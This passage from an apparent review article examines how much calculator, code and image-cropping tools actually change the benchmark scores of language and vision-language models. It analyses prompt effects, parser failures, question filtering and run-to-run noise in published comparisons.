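The totals are more trustworthy than the two large middle columns. A model that calls a calculator and gets back a useless stub may do worse than one that never had a calculator. The protocol effect therefore includes some damage from the stub, and the execution effect includes the recovery when real results replace it. The paper's overlap figures support this reading. GPT-4.1-mini solved 780 GSM8K items with the working calculator that it had failed with the stub, but it could solve 744 of them by ordinary reasoning and needed the tool for only 36. The blocked-crop test has much the same problem, since part of the apparent benefit comes from removing an obstacle that the experiment introduced.

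The style effect is easier to isolate because there is no tool whose poor results could also lower the score. It lowers Qwen3-32B's GSM8K score by nearly 13 points but barely lowers that of the smaller Qwen3-4B, so a stronger model is not necessarily less sensitive to the format.

All three models score lower with tools than without them, and the gap is wider on the original GSM8K questions, which have no distractors, than over all versions. On the original questions, GPT-4.1-mini scores 75.4% with the calculator and 93.2% without it, a gap of 17.8 points, compared with 14.1 over all versions. Distractors lower the scores for ordinary reasoning more than the scores with tools, although the paper presents them as the setting in which tools fail to help.

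Stopping too early seems to be a large part of the problem. In 58% to 70% of the classified failures of the two Qwen models on GSM8K, the agent had made too few successful calls to complete the calculation. The researchers then trained a small classifier that runs when the model is about to answer and can require another tool step. On held-out questions, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6% to 69.1%. Adding a prompt to reflect after each calculation raised it to 74.9%, still below the score for ordinary reasoning.

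Models can also have difficulty using the result a tool returns. In another condition, the calculator returned the correct final answer regardless of the model's query, yet GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.2%, below its 90.7% without any tool. GSM8K scoring required an exact match, so some of these failures may have been correct numbers in the wrong format.

The size of the tax on GSM8K is weak evidence about image agents. These models can already do most of the arithmetic in ordinary text, whereas a crop from the original file can supply detail that was missing from the first view. The design still works for images if the analysis accounts for the stub's own effect.

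### JSON calls against code calls

Another way to isolate the effect of the call format is to keep the tools the same and compare fixed-schema calls, usually in JSON (a text format of named fields and values), with code that calls the same functions. For example, to compute a circle's circumference and a square's area, a model using JSON writes two call objects, while a model using code can put both calls in one script.

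*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on 309 text-only items from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, using 14 models released between November 2024 and July 2026. Each function only returns the arguments it received, and the scorer checks whether the model called the right functions with the right values, so neither format can gain from better tool output.

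The fourteen models averaged 78.6% with JSON and 77.0% with code. Three OpenAI models pulled the code average down: GPT-4o fell from 81.9% with JSON to 55.0% with code, GPT-4.1 from 81.9% to 62.1%, and GPT-5.4-mini from 79.3% to 55.0%. All three tended to write a backslash and the letter n where the program needed a line break, so any script longer than one line failed with a syntax error and scored zero. The other eleven models averaged 78.0% with JSON and 82.3% with code, so this one formatting mistake in three models was enough to reverse the overall ranking.

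Patel and colleagues interpret the mistake as a gap in the models' ability, because the prompt explicitly asked for real line breaks and the smaller, older GPT-5-nano produced them. That interpretation is fair for the models in this harness. However, the models had to pass the script as a string inside another call, where an escaped line break is often correct. Scores might have been quite different if the sandbox had repaired the line breaks, much as Thyme's sandbox repairs indentation.

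JSON can also fail when a task requires many independent calls at once. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 issued every call in tasks of up to 70 calls, but its accuracy fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100. With code, it still issued all 100. GPT-5.6-Sol had no such limit with JSON, so this failure also depends on the model.

Code can also do things that a list of calls cannot, such as looping through hundreds of records and filtering them. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *E-Bench* with 323 text-only tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting app. They kept the ordinary tools and added one that runs Python, from which the model can call the same functions. All 11 models improved. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 68.8% to 81.1%, Gemini 3.5 Flash from 42.6% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3, which had the highest score without code, from 73.8% to 77.6%.

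The added code tool also gives the model a way to compute, so these gains don't come from format alone. The average number of tool calls per task fell from about 60 to 16 as single programs replaced long series of calls. On tasks where a model never used the code tool, its score changed only slightly. This suggests that adding one more tool description does little harm to agents that already have 25 to 33 tools, although those tasks were also the easier ones.

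For tasks with images, the closest comparison is in Apple's *MM-ToolSandBox*, where agents work through conversations containing several pictures. Code beat structured calls by 7.7 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and by 6.6 for Qwen 3.5-397B. GPT-5.4 gained only 1.2 points with code, or about 3 of the 258 tasks, which is within the run-to-run variation. Kimi 2.6 did better with structured calls. The formats were not fully separate, because the structured mode included a tool for running code. *MM-ToolSandBox* found no format that was better overall, and that is also the safest conclusion from the text-only tests. An advantage for one format in a single model does not show that code or image tools are better in general.

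### Malformed calls and unreadable answers

The effect of a malformed call depends on what the harness does next. In Ma and colleagues' study, when the harness cannot parse the arguments of a crop request, it returns an error message, and the model can use another turn to try again. In Patel and colleagues' test, a script that crashes scores zero for the whole question.

Final scores don't distinguish a badly chosen call from one that the software could not read. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for the robustness of tool-using agents, sorts failures by examining the raw output before it is parsed. It separates empty outputs, text without a readable call, and readable calls with the wrong name or parameters. Small Qwen2.5 models often returned empty outputs when the system prompt was long, typically because the run had hit a token cap or the fixed text around each turn had used up the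 allowance. Tool schemas lengthen the system prompt, so they could lower a score this way even if the model understood them perfectly.

A strict answer format can also reduce the number of calls. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes how open models stop calling tools when they must also follow a fixed output format, and proposes using the tools in one pass and formatting the answer in a second. A low calling rate may therefore be a side effect of the answer format.

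In *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long tasks in many software applications, most models succeeded less often when they made more tool-call errors, and the link was strongest for GPT-5. Task difficulty probably explains some of this link, since a hard task gives a model more chances to make errors and is also easier to fail.

Scoring also introduces errors. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), an audit of tool-calling tests, concludes that scores often reflect the evaluator more than the agent. The causes it lists include brittle matching and judges that give different verdicts on the same run. According to Patel and colleagues, the audit found that the language-model judge on the leaderboard they used reached a different verdict from human reviewers in 20% of cases. They avoided that judge by comparing function names and arguments directly.

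Even a small difference in how often the parser fails can change the measured score. Suppose 80% of a model's readable answers are correct under both protocols, but the parser fails on 1% of answers in the base run and 6% in the tool run. If unreadable answers count as wrong, the base run scores 79.2% and the tool run scores 75.2%, a drop of 4 points with no difference in the quality of the answers.

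Leaving unreadable answers out of the score can inflate it, because they may come from harder questions. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), a study of models that answer spatial questions by producing images rather than calling tools, reports scores with and without them. The parser could use 78.5% of the outputs from one model, SenseNova-Vision-7B-MoT. The model scored 32.70 and ranked seventh when the rest were counted as zero, but scored 45.11 and ranked third when they were left out. The paper treats the first score as official and the second as a diagnostic, since each model's second score covers a different subset of the questions. The most useful figure to add to a comparison of protocols is the share of unreadable outputs in each run, because it shows how much of the score gap those outputs could account for.

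## Gains and losses by benchmark in open models with zoom and code tools

Two studies from 2026 ran the same open-model weights with and without tools on many benchmarks. In June, Guo and colleagues tested Thyme and DeepEyesV2 on photographs, text reading, charts and mathematics. In August, Wang and colleagues tested six models, including Thyme, on fine visual detail. All seven models date from 2025 and have 4 to 8 billion parameters. Both studies changed the prompt along with the tools, so the score differences below include some of the prompt and format effects described above.

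### Six models on tests of fine detail

Each cell gives the score with tools, the score without them and the tool gap in points.

| Model | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | VisualProbe | MME-RealWorld-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 / 83.3 (0.0) | 75.0 / 76.4 (−1.4) | 72.0 / 72.6 (−0.6) | 42.9 / 42.9 (0.0) | 54.7 / 54.9 (−0.2) |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.8 / 81.2 (+3.6) | 74.0 / 74.4 (−0.4) | 68.2 / 64.0 (+4.2) | 37.3 / 29.7 (+7.6) | 64.4 / 54.4 (+10.0) |
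| Mini-o3 | 87.8 / 82.3 (+5.5) | 76.8 / 72.0 (+4.8) | 73.2 / 67.4 (+5.8) | 55.0 / 33.7 (+21.3) | 65.5 / 53.6 (+11.9) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 / 84.2 (+6.9) | 83.9 / 78.9 (+5.0) | 79.5 / 75.7 (+3.8) | 48.6 / 36.9 (+11.7) | 51.0 / 54.7 (−3.7) |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 86.4 / 82.0 (+4.4) | 80.1 / 80.1 (0.0) | 75.3 / 76.9 (−1.6) | 45.7 / 38.9 (+6.8) | 49.0 / 50.3 (−1.3) |
| Thyme | 83.2 / 80.2 (+3.0) | 78.3 / 74.7 (+3.6) | 73.0 / 68.2 (+4.8) | 46.2 / 43.7 (+2.6) | 55.2 / 48.9 (+6.3) |

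The gap is positive in 20 of the 30 comparisons, zero in 3 and negative in 7. Mini-o3 gains on every benchmark, and its 21.3-point gain on VisualProbe is about 110 more correct answers out of 515. DeepEyes's gap is close to zero on every benchmark, even though the model crops about once per question on V*. Qwen3-VL-8B gains about 13 correct answers on V* and loses about 70 on the much larger MME-RealWorld-Lite.

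The gaps on VisualProbe are large partly because the models fail most of its questions without tools. Mini-o3 gets 66.3% of VisualProbe questions wrong when it answers directly, but only 17.7% of V* questions. Tools reduce the number of errors it makes by 32% on VisualProbe and 31% on V*. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the reduction is smaller on VisualProbe (19%) than on V* (44%).

Mini-o3's large gap between its scores with and without tools also depends on a weak score without them. DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Mini-o3 and Thyme all started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but their VisualProbe scores without tools range from 29.7% to 43.7%. Mini-o3 with tools beats Thyme without tools by 11.3 points, about half of Mini-o3's own gap. Mini-o3's training may have made it worse at answering without a crop, in which case its gap would partly reflect that loss.

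Two scores in the MME-RealWorld-Lite column look suspicious. Pixel Reasoner's 64.4% with tools is identical to the score Hong and colleagues list for it on the full MME-RealWorld, where models tend to score higher. Thyme, for example, scores 64.8% on the full test and 55.2% on the Lite version, according to its developers, Zhang and colleagues. If Pixel Reasoner's score came from the full test, its 10-point gap compares two different tests. Mini-o3's 65.5% is also at least 10 points above the scores of the other four models. Both scores could still be correct, but these two models' gaps are weaker evidence than the rest until someone reruns the tests.

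Wang and colleagues also looked for the runs that produced the gains on V*. They measured how far each crop moved the model towards the right answer, compared with an irrelevant crop. In 20.9% of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs, the model was not already confident in the right answer, at least one crop helped, and the model stopped soon enough. These runs added 7.6 points to its score, while the rest slightly lowered it. For Mini-o3, such runs made up 45.0% of the total and contributed 3.3 points of its 5.5-point gain. Some of this concentration results from the method, which includes a run in the group only if a crop moved the model towards the right answer. The size of the group is more informative, since it suggests that most of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls on V* could add little.

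### Thyme and DeepEyesV2 on fifteen benchmarks

Guo and colleagues ran each agent as released, then again with a prompt that forbade code and asked for reasoning in text. Among their benchmarks not described above, TreeBench covers structured reasoning about natural scenes, OCRBench and SEED-Bench-2-Plus cover reading text in images, and MathVision, WeMath, DynaMath and LogicVista cover mathematics and logic.

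| Benchmark | Thyme: tools / none | Gap | DeepEyesV2: tools / none | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 82.7 / 83.8 | −1.1 | 82.2 / 80.6 | +1.6 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 77.0 / 78.5 | −1.5 | 76.1 / 74.8 | +1.3 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 72.5 / 72.3 | +0.2 | 72.3 / 71.1 | +1.2 |
| TreeBench | 38.8 / 37.5 | +1.3 | 41.5 / 33.1 | +8.4 |
| OCRBench | 86.5 / 87.5 | −1.0 | 81.4 / 86.6 | −5.2 |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus | 70.2 / 69.7 | +0.5 | 69.8 / 71.2 | −1.4 |
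| CharXiv, descriptive | 73.3 / 73.3 | 0.0 | 75.7 / 77.0 | −1.3 |
| CharXiv, reasoning | 43.8 / 43.0 | +0.8 | 45.9 / 46.2 | −0.3 |
| ChartQA | 87.7 / 87.2 | +0.5 | 88.1 / 83.3 | +4.8 |
| MathVista | 71.9 / 71.7 | +0.2 | 72.5 / 73.8 | −1.3 |
| MathVerse | 47.3 / 41.6 | +5.7 | 52.2 / 48.6 | +3.6 |
| MathVision | 25.5 / 24.9 | +0.6 | 28.4 / 28.5 | −0.1 |
| WeMath | 37.5 / 37.5 | 0.0 | 37.8 / 43.1 | −5.3 |
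| DynaMath | 54.1 / 54.3 | −0.2 | 57.6 / 57.9 | −0.3 |
| LogicVista | 48.3 / 47.4 | +0.9 | 48.1 / 49.2 | −1.1 |

Thyme's gap is within 1.5 points of zero on every test except MathVerse, one of the fifteen, where it gains 5.7 points, or about 220 correct answers. Thyme called its tool on only 48 of the 3,940 MathVerse questions. Among those 48, 11 answers that were wrong in the run without tools became right and none became wrong, which accounts for 0.3 points. The other 5.4 points come from questions that Thyme answered without calling a tool in either run. Almost all of the MathVerse gap is therefore due to the difference between the two prompts, plus some random variation.

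The prompt that forbids code may have hurt the models on other tests too. The three largest gains in the table are DeepEyesV2's on TreeBench, Thyme's on MathVerse and DeepEyesV2's on ChartQA. In each case, the agent without tools scores lower than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from: 33.1% against 37.0% on TreeBench, 41.6% against 45.6% on MathVerse, and 83.3% against 86.2% on ChartQA. Guo and colleagues describe the tool-free condition as outside what the agents saw in training. DeepEyesV2's gain on MathVerse is more convincing, because its score without tools, 48.6%, is 3 points above the original model's.

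Some of the losses also depend on which study's scores are used. On OCRBench, DeepEyesV2 scores 81.4% with tools in this study, but Hong and colleagues, who developed it, report 88.2%. Their figure would turn the loss of 5.2 points into a gain of 1.6. Their scores on the two parts of CharXiv are also about 3 points higher, enough to reverse the small losses there. On WeMath, the two studies' scores with tools are close (37.8% and 38.1%), so the loss there doesn't depend on an unusually poor tool run.

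The WeMath loss looks larger in the headline score than in plain accuracy. DeepEyesV2 answered 1,103 of the 1,740 questions (63%) correctly with tools, so the headline score of 37.8 must use a stricter formula. With tools, 9.4% of answers changed from wrong to right and 13.0% from right to wrong, a net loss of 3.6 points in plain accuracy.

### Fixed and broken answers

The next table covers only questions where the agent called a tool, and compares each answer with the same agent's answer when tools were forbidden.

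| Agent and task | Questions with a call | Right both times | Wrong both times | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2, photographs | 2,195 | 59.1% | 24.8% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| DeepEyesV2, text reading | 3,275 | 69.7% | 20.4% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepEyesV2, charts | 7,499 | 68.1% | 17.6% | 7.4% | 6.8% |
| DeepEyesV2, mathematics and logic | 15,175 | 39.8% | 37.1% | 11.4% | 11.6% |
| DeepEyesV2, all | 28,144 | 52.3% | 29.0% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
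| Thyme, all | 804 | 71.3% | 20.3% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

With tools, DeepEyesV2 corrected about 2,600 wrong answers and introduced about as many new errors. More than half of the questions are mathematics, so the overall figures mostly reflect performance there. On photographs alone, corrections are somewhat more common than new errors. Thyme's overall rates are based on only 36 corrections and 32 new errors.

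DeepEyesV2 called tools on practically every question, including all 191 in V*, while Thyme called them on about 3%. Hong and colleagues describe DeepEyesV2 as having learned to use tools selectively, which is hard to reconcile with these runs. The frequent calls may result from its published system prompt, under which the model "MUST use the python tool" whenever this could improve its understanding.

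LogicVista gives a rough idea of how many answers change for reasons other than tool use. Thyme called no tools there, yet the breakdown by question implies that about 52 of its 447 answers were fixed and 48 were broken. DeepEyesV2 called a tool on all 447 questions, and about 68 answers were fixed and 73 were broken. The models differ, so Thyme's result can't simply be subtracted from DeepEyesV2's. But a new prompt and ordinary variation were enough to change more than a fifth of Thyme's answers, so many of the fixes and breaks in the table probably have little to do with tools.

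The counts of fixed and broken questions don't always match the published scores. When an agent calls a tool on every question, the share fixed minus the share broken should equal the tool gap. On HR-Bench 8K, DeepEyesV2's counts give a loss of 0.6 points, while its scores give a gain of 1.2. The two sets of figures may come from different runs. A gap of about a point in this study shouldn't count as evidence for or against tools.

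### Which solved questions needed tools

Guo and colleagues report overlaps of 93.2% for DeepEyesV2 and 96.0% for Thyme, counting questions that either the same agent without tools or a separate text-only model also solved. If only the agent's own answers without tools are counted, the breakdown by benchmark gives overlaps of about 85% and 91%. So more than half of the questions that DeepEyesV2 got right with tools but wrong without them count as solvable without tools only because the text-only model solved them.

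This makes 93.2% a poor estimate of what DeepEyesV2 could do by itself, but the figure still supports the narrower claim that a model of similar size can solve most of these questions without tools.

MathVision has the largest tool-only share, at 25.7% of DeepEyesV2's solved questions and 19.8% of Thyme's. For Thyme that is about 150 questions, but it called a tool on only 8 questions in the whole benchmark, so at least 142 of its "tool-only" successes involved no tool. Both agents fail more than 70% of MathVision, and on a test this hard, small changes in wording or lucky guesses can produce many answers that are right in one run and wrong in the next.

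At the other extreme, on OCRBench, both references missed only 0.7% of the questions DeepEyesV2 answered correctly, or about six questions. Cropping adds little when a model can already read the text.

### Why the studies disagree about Thyme

On V*, Guo and colleagues find that tools lower Thyme's score by 1.1 points, while Wang and colleagues find that tools raise it by 3.0 points, even though both groups tested the same released model. Their results on HR-Bench differ in a similar way, and the full set of scores shows why.

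| Thyme run | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, Zhang and colleagues | 82.2 | 77.0 | 72.0 |
| Tools, Guo and colleagues | 82.7 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Tools, Wang and colleagues | 83.2 | 78.3 | 73.0 |
| No tools, Guo and colleagues | 83.8 | 78.5 | 72.3 |
| No tools, Wang and colleagues | 80.2 | 74.7 | 68.2 |

Thyme's scores without tools differ by 3.6 to 4.1 points, always in the same direction, while its scores with tools agree to within 1.3 points.

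The prompt is the most likely cause. Guo and colleagues explicitly forbade code. Wang and colleagues used their generic prompt, which asks for a boxed answer, whereas Thyme was rewarded in training for putting its reasoning and answer in separate tags. The generic prompt also has no instruction about code, so Thyme might still have written some as it did in training, and the harness would have treated it as ordinary text and returned no result. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but running both prompts in one harness would be an easy way to do so.

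Decoding, the procedure for choosing each next word, is a less likely cause. Wang and colleagues set Thyme to pick the most probable word almost every time in both runs. Guo and colleagues used VLMEvalKit, an evaluation package that Thyme's developers also used. Differences in decoding or image processing would probably have changed the tool scores too, but those barely differ. Differences between the language models that judged unclear answers would probably also have changed the tool scores, unless one of those models handled the boxed format badly.

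Sample noise could explain the disagreement on V* if that test is considered by itself. The loss in Guo and colleagues' results comes from about 4 answers that were corrected and 6 that became wrong, and only 1 of the corrections and 4 of the new errors followed a tool call. Chance is a weaker explanation for all three tests together, because Wang and colleagues' scores without tools are lower on each test by nearly the same amount.

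Neither gap is strong evidence about the value of cropping. Thyme called its tool on 31 of the 191 V* questions in one study and averaged 0.1 calls per question in the other. When Wang and colleagues replaced its crops with irrelevant ones, Thyme still scored higher than it did without tools, by 2.0 points on V*, 3.2 on HR-Bench 4K and 5.9 on HR-Bench 8K. Most of the gain they measured for Thyme therefore doesn't depend on what the crops contain.

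### Small details in large images

Tools help most clearly with small details, where a crop can give the model pixels it did not have before. In one of Thyme's published examples, the model has to read a street sign near the bottom of a very large photograph. The answer options include "MACHIGAN", "MICHIGUN" and "MICHIGAN", which differ by single letters, so locating the sign is not enough. The model crops a strip 300 pixels wide and 100 high, doubles its size and reads the name correctly.

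Results by subject on the full MME-RealWorld fit this explanation. Compared with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Thyme improves by 14.8 points on perception questions about driving scenes and 10.5 on surveillance images. It improves by only 1.4 on text reading and 2.0 on diagrams and tables, where the original model already scores 87% and 79%. These gains include the effect of Thyme's training, so they don't isolate the effect of its tools. The harder subjects also leave more errors to correct, but Thyme's improvement on them is larger even as a share of those errors.

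A crop helps only if it shows the right region and adds detail the model needs. In one example, Thyme correctly reads a train's number as 2001 from the full photograph, then crops an irrelevant area and treats the result as confirmation. A language model that judged DeepEyesV2's tool use on V* classed 52.9% of its runs as failed or non-contributory. This may explain why a model that crops on every question gains so little there.

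### Charts readable at a glance

Most ChartQA charts seem legible without enlargement. Thyme used its tool on 9 of the 2,500 questions and scored about 87% with or without it. DeepEyesV2 called a tool on every question, but the same judge classed 78.7% of these runs as merely confirming a conclusion the model had already reached. The main evidence that more charts need enlargement is DeepEyesV2's 4.8-point gain with tools, but its low score without them makes that gain hard to interpret.

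CharXiv's reasoning questions are much harder, with scores below 50%, and tools make almost no difference there either. The hard part may be deciding what to compare. In one failure, Thyme has to find the machine with the highest occupancy rate on a dashboard. It writes down 72.2% for telehandlers and 78.8% for excavators, then chooses telehandlers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a missing crop. A crop might have given Thyme more reliable numbers, but it should not have chosen telehandlers based on the numbers it already had.

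### Arithmetic

Code makes a calculation reliable once the model has set it up correctly. In one of Thyme's examples, the task is to find two constants in a formula that relates a goose's weight to its cooking time. Thyme works out the equations from a small table, then uses Python to calculate a logarithm and a power, both of which are easy to get slightly wrong in text. In another example, the task is to find a side of a right triangle with a hypotenuse of 9 and an angle of 60 degrees. Python correctly multiplies 0.5 by 9, but Thyme has confused two sides of the triangle, so the result is the length of the wrong side.

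Many problems in these benchmarks probably resemble the triangle problem, with easy arithmetic and a diagram that is hard to interpret. That would explain why tools make little difference to either agent on MathVista, MathVision and DynaMath, but not why DeepEyesV2 gains on MathVerse and loses on WeMath.

Code may be replacing useful written reasoning. DeepEyesV2 writes an average of 774 tokens per WeMath question without tools, compared with 483 with them. But on MathVerse it also writes more without tools, 917 tokens against 573, and its score is lower, so longer reasoning alone can't explain both results.

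### Spatial relations

A crop can remove the information needed to answer a spatial question. If the question is whether a dog is to the left of a bicycle on the far side of a square, separate close-ups make the dog and the bicycle easier to recognise, but neither shows their relative position. The model has to recover that from the crop coordinates or from the original picture, which is still in its context. Questions about a whole scene carry a similar risk. When asked to count the awning-tricycles in a large photograph, Thyme enlarged one area at the lower left, found none and answered that the image contained none, even though the crop didn't show the rest of the scene.

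The published scores don't show how often this happens. Thyme improves on its original model by 6.7 points on V*'s spatial questions and 5.3 on its attribute questions. On HR-Bench 4K, it gains 10.8 points on questions about several objects and 5.8 on questions about one. These results show no sign that cropping harms spatial reasoning, but they include the effects of training, and Thyme rarely crops. Lost context might also explain why both Qwen3-VL models lose points on MME-RealWorld-Lite, but testing that would require their tool gaps for each question type.

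## Results for leading general models on tasks built to need tools

On many older benchmarks, small open models could answer most questions from a single view of the image, so tools could add little. Several groups have since built tests from questions that a model should not be able to answer without tools, and have run larger general-purpose models on them. The difference between scores with and without tools is often much bigger on these tests, partly because of how the groups chose the questions.

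### How test builders pick the questions

TIR-Bench, which Li and colleagues released in November 2025, has 1,215 questions across 13 tasks, such as solving mazes, reading upside-down text and finding the odd character among near-identical ones. It relies mainly on human judgement to decide which questions need tools. For several tasks, annotators had to write or select questions that they believed a model could not answer without manipulating the image.

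In *Beyond Seeing*, Guo, Tyagi and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that tested Thyme and DeepEyesV2, describe VisualToolBench, a set of 1,204 tasks filtered by difficulty. Contributors wrote each task and graded answers from o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a task stayed in the set only if at least two of the three models failed it. Reviewers then discarded tasks that did not require image manipulation. The filter selects hard tasks, but tools don't necessarily help with those. The filtering also puts those three models at a disadvantage against models that weren't used in it.

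For AgentVista, Su and colleagues started from more than 300,000 images and ended with 209 tasks. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro without tools and removed the tasks it solved. Every task also requires at least two categories of tool, so most solutions combine examining an image closely with looking up information.

The benchmark in *OpenVisTool* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the most direct filter for questions that need tools. Three models answered each chart and table question five times with tools and five times without. A question was kept if at least one model's success rate was at least 40 percentage points higher with tools. That left 110 of 2,162 chart questions (about 5%) and 126 of 5,522 table questions (about 2%). The benchmark's other 323 items were not filtered this way. They involve finding tiny targets on computer screens, searching large photographs, and rebuilding web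 pages from pictures of them.

### How the choice raises the tool gap

The invented model from earlier has a tool gap of 3 points, because tools fix 15 of its 50 failures and break 9 of its 150 successes. If a test builder keeps only the 50 failures, the tools have no successes to break, and the gap rises to 15 out of 50, or 30 points, even though the tools work exactly as well as before.

Chance can account for much of that increase. In the version of the example with 40 toss-up questions, about 20 of the 50 failures are questions the model gets right half the time. If it tried the 50 questions again without tools, it would get about 10 right, or 20%, so 20 of the 30 points could appear without tools. To avoid this, test builders need to run the tool-free condition again after filtering, ideally with models that weren't used to filter the questions.

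Noise also affects a filter that selects questions by the gain from tools. Suppose a model gets a chart question right half the time, with or without tools. If it is run five times each way, the runs with tools will score at least 40 points higher about 17% of the time. With three such models, the chance that at least one passes the threshold is 43%. So tools probably make no difference on some of the selected chart and table questions. A model that wasn't used in the filter would show no gain on those questions, which would shrink its measured tool gap.

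A test filtered for tasks that need tools can still show whether a model knows how to use them, but not how much tools would add for an ordinary user reading a typical chart.

### Where o3 gained on TIR-Bench

With OpenAI's code interpreter, o3's score on TIR-Bench rose from 26.9% to 46.0%, and o4-mini's from 21.2% to 37.5%. Both models date from April 2025. The runs with and without tools went through different services, but o3's 19-point gain over 1,215 questions is too large to be chance. The gains vary widely by task.

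| Task | Questions | o3, no tools | o3 with code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word search (odd characters) | 100 | 4.0 | 64.0 | +60.0 |
| Rotated text | 60 | 8.3 | 53.3 | +45.0 |
| Rotation game | 75 | 33.3 | 77.3 | +44.0 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 50 | 34.0 | 66.0 | +32.0 |
| Mathematics | 120 | 24.2 | 50.0 | +25.8 |
| Colour | 100 | 36.0 | 55.0 | +19.0 |
| Low-light images | 50 | 28.0 | 42.0 | +14.0 |
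| Maze | 120 | 29.2 | 42.5 | +13.3 |
| Visual search | 120 | 47.5 | 57.5 | +10.0 |
| Jigsaw | 120 | 10.8 | 16.4 | +5.6 |
| Instrument reading | 80 | 17.5 | 21.3 | +3.8 |
| Spot the difference | 100 | 37.2 | 41.0 | +3.8 |
| Proportion of the image an object fills | 120 | 34.2 | 31.7 | −2.5 |

The top three tasks contain 19% of the questions but account for more than half of the total gain, so a different mix of tasks would give a very different overall gap. o3 gained about 12 correct answers out of 120 on visual search, the task most like V*, but only three out of 80 on instrument reading, even though reading a dial is an obvious use for zooming in.

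Word search is a convincing example of a task that needs code. Without tools, no model scored above 12%, but with code, o3 and o4-mini both scored above 50%. A program can compare characters pixel by pixel, which is very hard to do by eye.

The rotated-text task doesn't strictly need a tool. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller model than o3, scored 48.3% on it without rotating anything, against 8.3% for o3. So o3's 45-point gain mostly makes up for a weakness that the smaller model doesn't share. The proportion task doesn't need a tool either. Li and colleagues expected it to require a program that outlines objects, which o3 did not have, but Grok-4 got by far the best score, 53.3%, without any tools.

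Knowing how to use a tool also matters. In the rotation game, the model has to work out a picture's angle of rotation. Li and colleagues gave several models a rotation tool and tried three prompts. Most models did best when the prompt told them to test each angle in the answer options. Some of the benefit of tools on this task comes from a strategy that the prompt can supply.

### Prompts and missing tools on VisualToolBench

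VisualToolBench offers six tools, the most important of which runs Python code on the image. A model passes a task only if its answer meets every requirement that the task's author marked as critical. In the original tests, GPT-5 (August 2025) did best, passing 18.7% of tasks at high reasoning effort and 17.0% at its default effort.

Guo, Tyagi and colleagues then tested the models with a weaker system prompt, without the image tool, and without any tools. GPT-5's performance fell by between 11% and 14% across these conditions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by 2.7% without tools. GPT-5 still had its tools under the weaker prompt, but its performance fell nearly as much as when they were removed. Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)* page, which hosts the leaderboard, attributes GPT-5's whole loss to missing tools, although the 11% to 14% range includes the result with the weaker prompt.

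The reported percentages could mean percentage points or a share of the original score. The loss would take GPT-5 from 17% to between 3% and 6% on the first reading, and to about 15% on the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro would gain about 33 tasks on the first reading and 4 on the second, and 4 tasks would be well within the error margin on its leaderboard score. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the two models' scores moved in opposite directions than of how far either moved.

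The harness also affects these scores. Guo, Tyagi and colleagues found that models could not see an image placed in a tool's reply, so they added a separate user message containing it. Without this fix, the models could not have seen the images they cropped. On tasks with several user turns, which make up half of the benchmark, GPT-5's share of valid tool calls was 35%, down from 86% on single-turn tasks. Every other model's share also fell, to below 42%. Because the drop occurred in every model, the harness may have caused some of the failed calls. If so, the multi-turn scores understate what working tools could add.

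On 24 November 2026, the leaderboard had these models at the top:

| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 44.8% ± 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 29.2% ± 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 29.0% ± 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 27.5% ± 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 26.9% ± 0.5 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 18.7% ± 0.3 |

The list includes no GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model. It also has no scores without tools, so the rise since GPT-5 could come from better visual perception, better use of tools, or both. The later conference version of *Beyond Seeing* describes Gemini models in general as gaining nothing from tools, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only example in its abstract. Results on AgentVista suggest that Gemini 3 Pro does benefit from tools.

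### Search and image work on AgentVista

In one AgentVista task, an agent has to match a floor in one photograph to a product, look up the product's specifications and work out the cost of covering a room. Cropping the photograph may help to identify the floor, but it won't show how many square metres come in a box. Because search supplies facts that are not in the image, a gain from search is weak evidence that a model reasons better with pictures.

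Su and colleagues tested the two kinds of tool separately on two models from 2025, adapting the prompt slightly for each condition. Each of the 209 tasks accounts for about half a percentage point of the score.

| Tools available | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.27% (57 correct) | 17.70% (37 correct) |
| Search only | 26.32% (55 correct) | 13.40% (28 correct) |
| Image tools only | 20.10% (42 correct) | 17.22% (36 correct) |
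| None | 18.18% (38 correct) | 13.40% (28 correct) |

Gemini 3 Pro answered 19 more questions correctly with the full set of tools than with none. Search alone added 17 and image tools alone added 4, but image tools added only 2 when the model already had search. Most of the gain therefore came from access to outside facts.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the opposite pattern. It gained 8 correct answers with image tools alone, none with search alone, and 9 with both. Su and colleagues conclude that Gemini can read the visual clues directly and mainly needs facts, while Claude relies more on manipulating the image. This explanation is reasonable, although Claude models used web search more than any other tool when they had the full set.

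The counts are too small to support detailed conclusions. Gemini's 19-answer gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its 4-answer gain from image tools is not significant, because a single pair of runs needs a gain of at least six. Claude's 9-answer gain would be significant only if no more than 17 answers changed in total.

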